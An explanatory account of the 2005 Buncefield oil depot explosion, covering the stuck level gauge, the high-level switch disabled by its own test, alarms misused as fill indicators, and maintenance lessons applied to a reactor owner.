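At the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, Tank 912 had two instruments to prevent overfilling. A gauge displayed the fuel level in the control room. A separate high-level switch was supposed to close the inlet valves and sound an alarm if the level rose too far. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency, which regulate such sites together as the Competent Authority.

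On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow into the tank. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, so the level on the screen stopped rising while the tank continued to fill. The control room had three high-level alarms for this tank, but all three used the gauge's reading, so none sounded. At 05:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof, and the switch did not respond.

More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour formed a cloud about 360 metres across. Just after six o'clock somebody pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but there could have been many more casualties on a working day, when the industrial estate next door was busier.

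The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called in a contractor. Nobody established the cause. The supervisors logged only some of the faults, so the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck.

The switch failed for a different reason. To test it, a technician raised a lever, which set off the alarm circuit as a full tank would. The lever then had to return to the horizontal, where a padlock held it. A third position, below the horizontal, was for a low-level version of the switch and disabled this one. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. Without the padlock, the lever could stay or fall below the horizontal after a test, leaving the switch disabled.

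HSE warned other operators that such a switch could appear to work when tested and be inoperative afterwards. The earlier formulas for missed emergencies apply only if a sensor works right after its test. On Tank 912, the test itself could disable the switch, so more frequent testing would not have solved the problem. HSE's *TAV 'Checkable' Level Switches* tells operators to confirm that the switch triggers the alarms and shutdown, and then to check that the lever is back in place and secured. The manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping, which is a better solution because it does not depend on anyone remembering the check.

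The depot had already accepted long periods without this protection. In April 2004 staff knew that an earlier switch on Tank 912 didn't work, but the depot kept using the tank until a new switch arrived on 1 July. It also used another busy petrol tank for at least nine months without a working switch. The Competent Authority points out that the unreliable gauge and the disabled switch each made the depot more dependent on the other.

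The alarms had also lost much of their value as warnings, because supervisors routinely used them to tell when a tank was nearly full. They sometimes let the level pass the "high" alarm, and occasionally the "high-high" alarm above it. They were short of storage space and had no direct reading of the flow from two of the three pipelines. Managers had given them no proper procedure for filling tanks, so it would be unfair to blame carelessness in the control room.

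Comparing the level with the flow could have exposed the stuck gauge. Later versions of the gauging software could sound an alarm when the level didn't match the filling data, but the depot had not upgraded. The gauge stuck two and a half hours before the tank overflowed, so even a slow check would have left time to stop the flow.

The reactor's owner can apply this to everyday maintenance. Each bypass should have a time limit and a named person responsible for it, and the control system should stop the feed when the limit expires. After every test, a second technician should confirm that the sensor is measuring the process again. If an instrument fails twice in a month, somebody should look for the cause, even if the fault clears in seconds each time.
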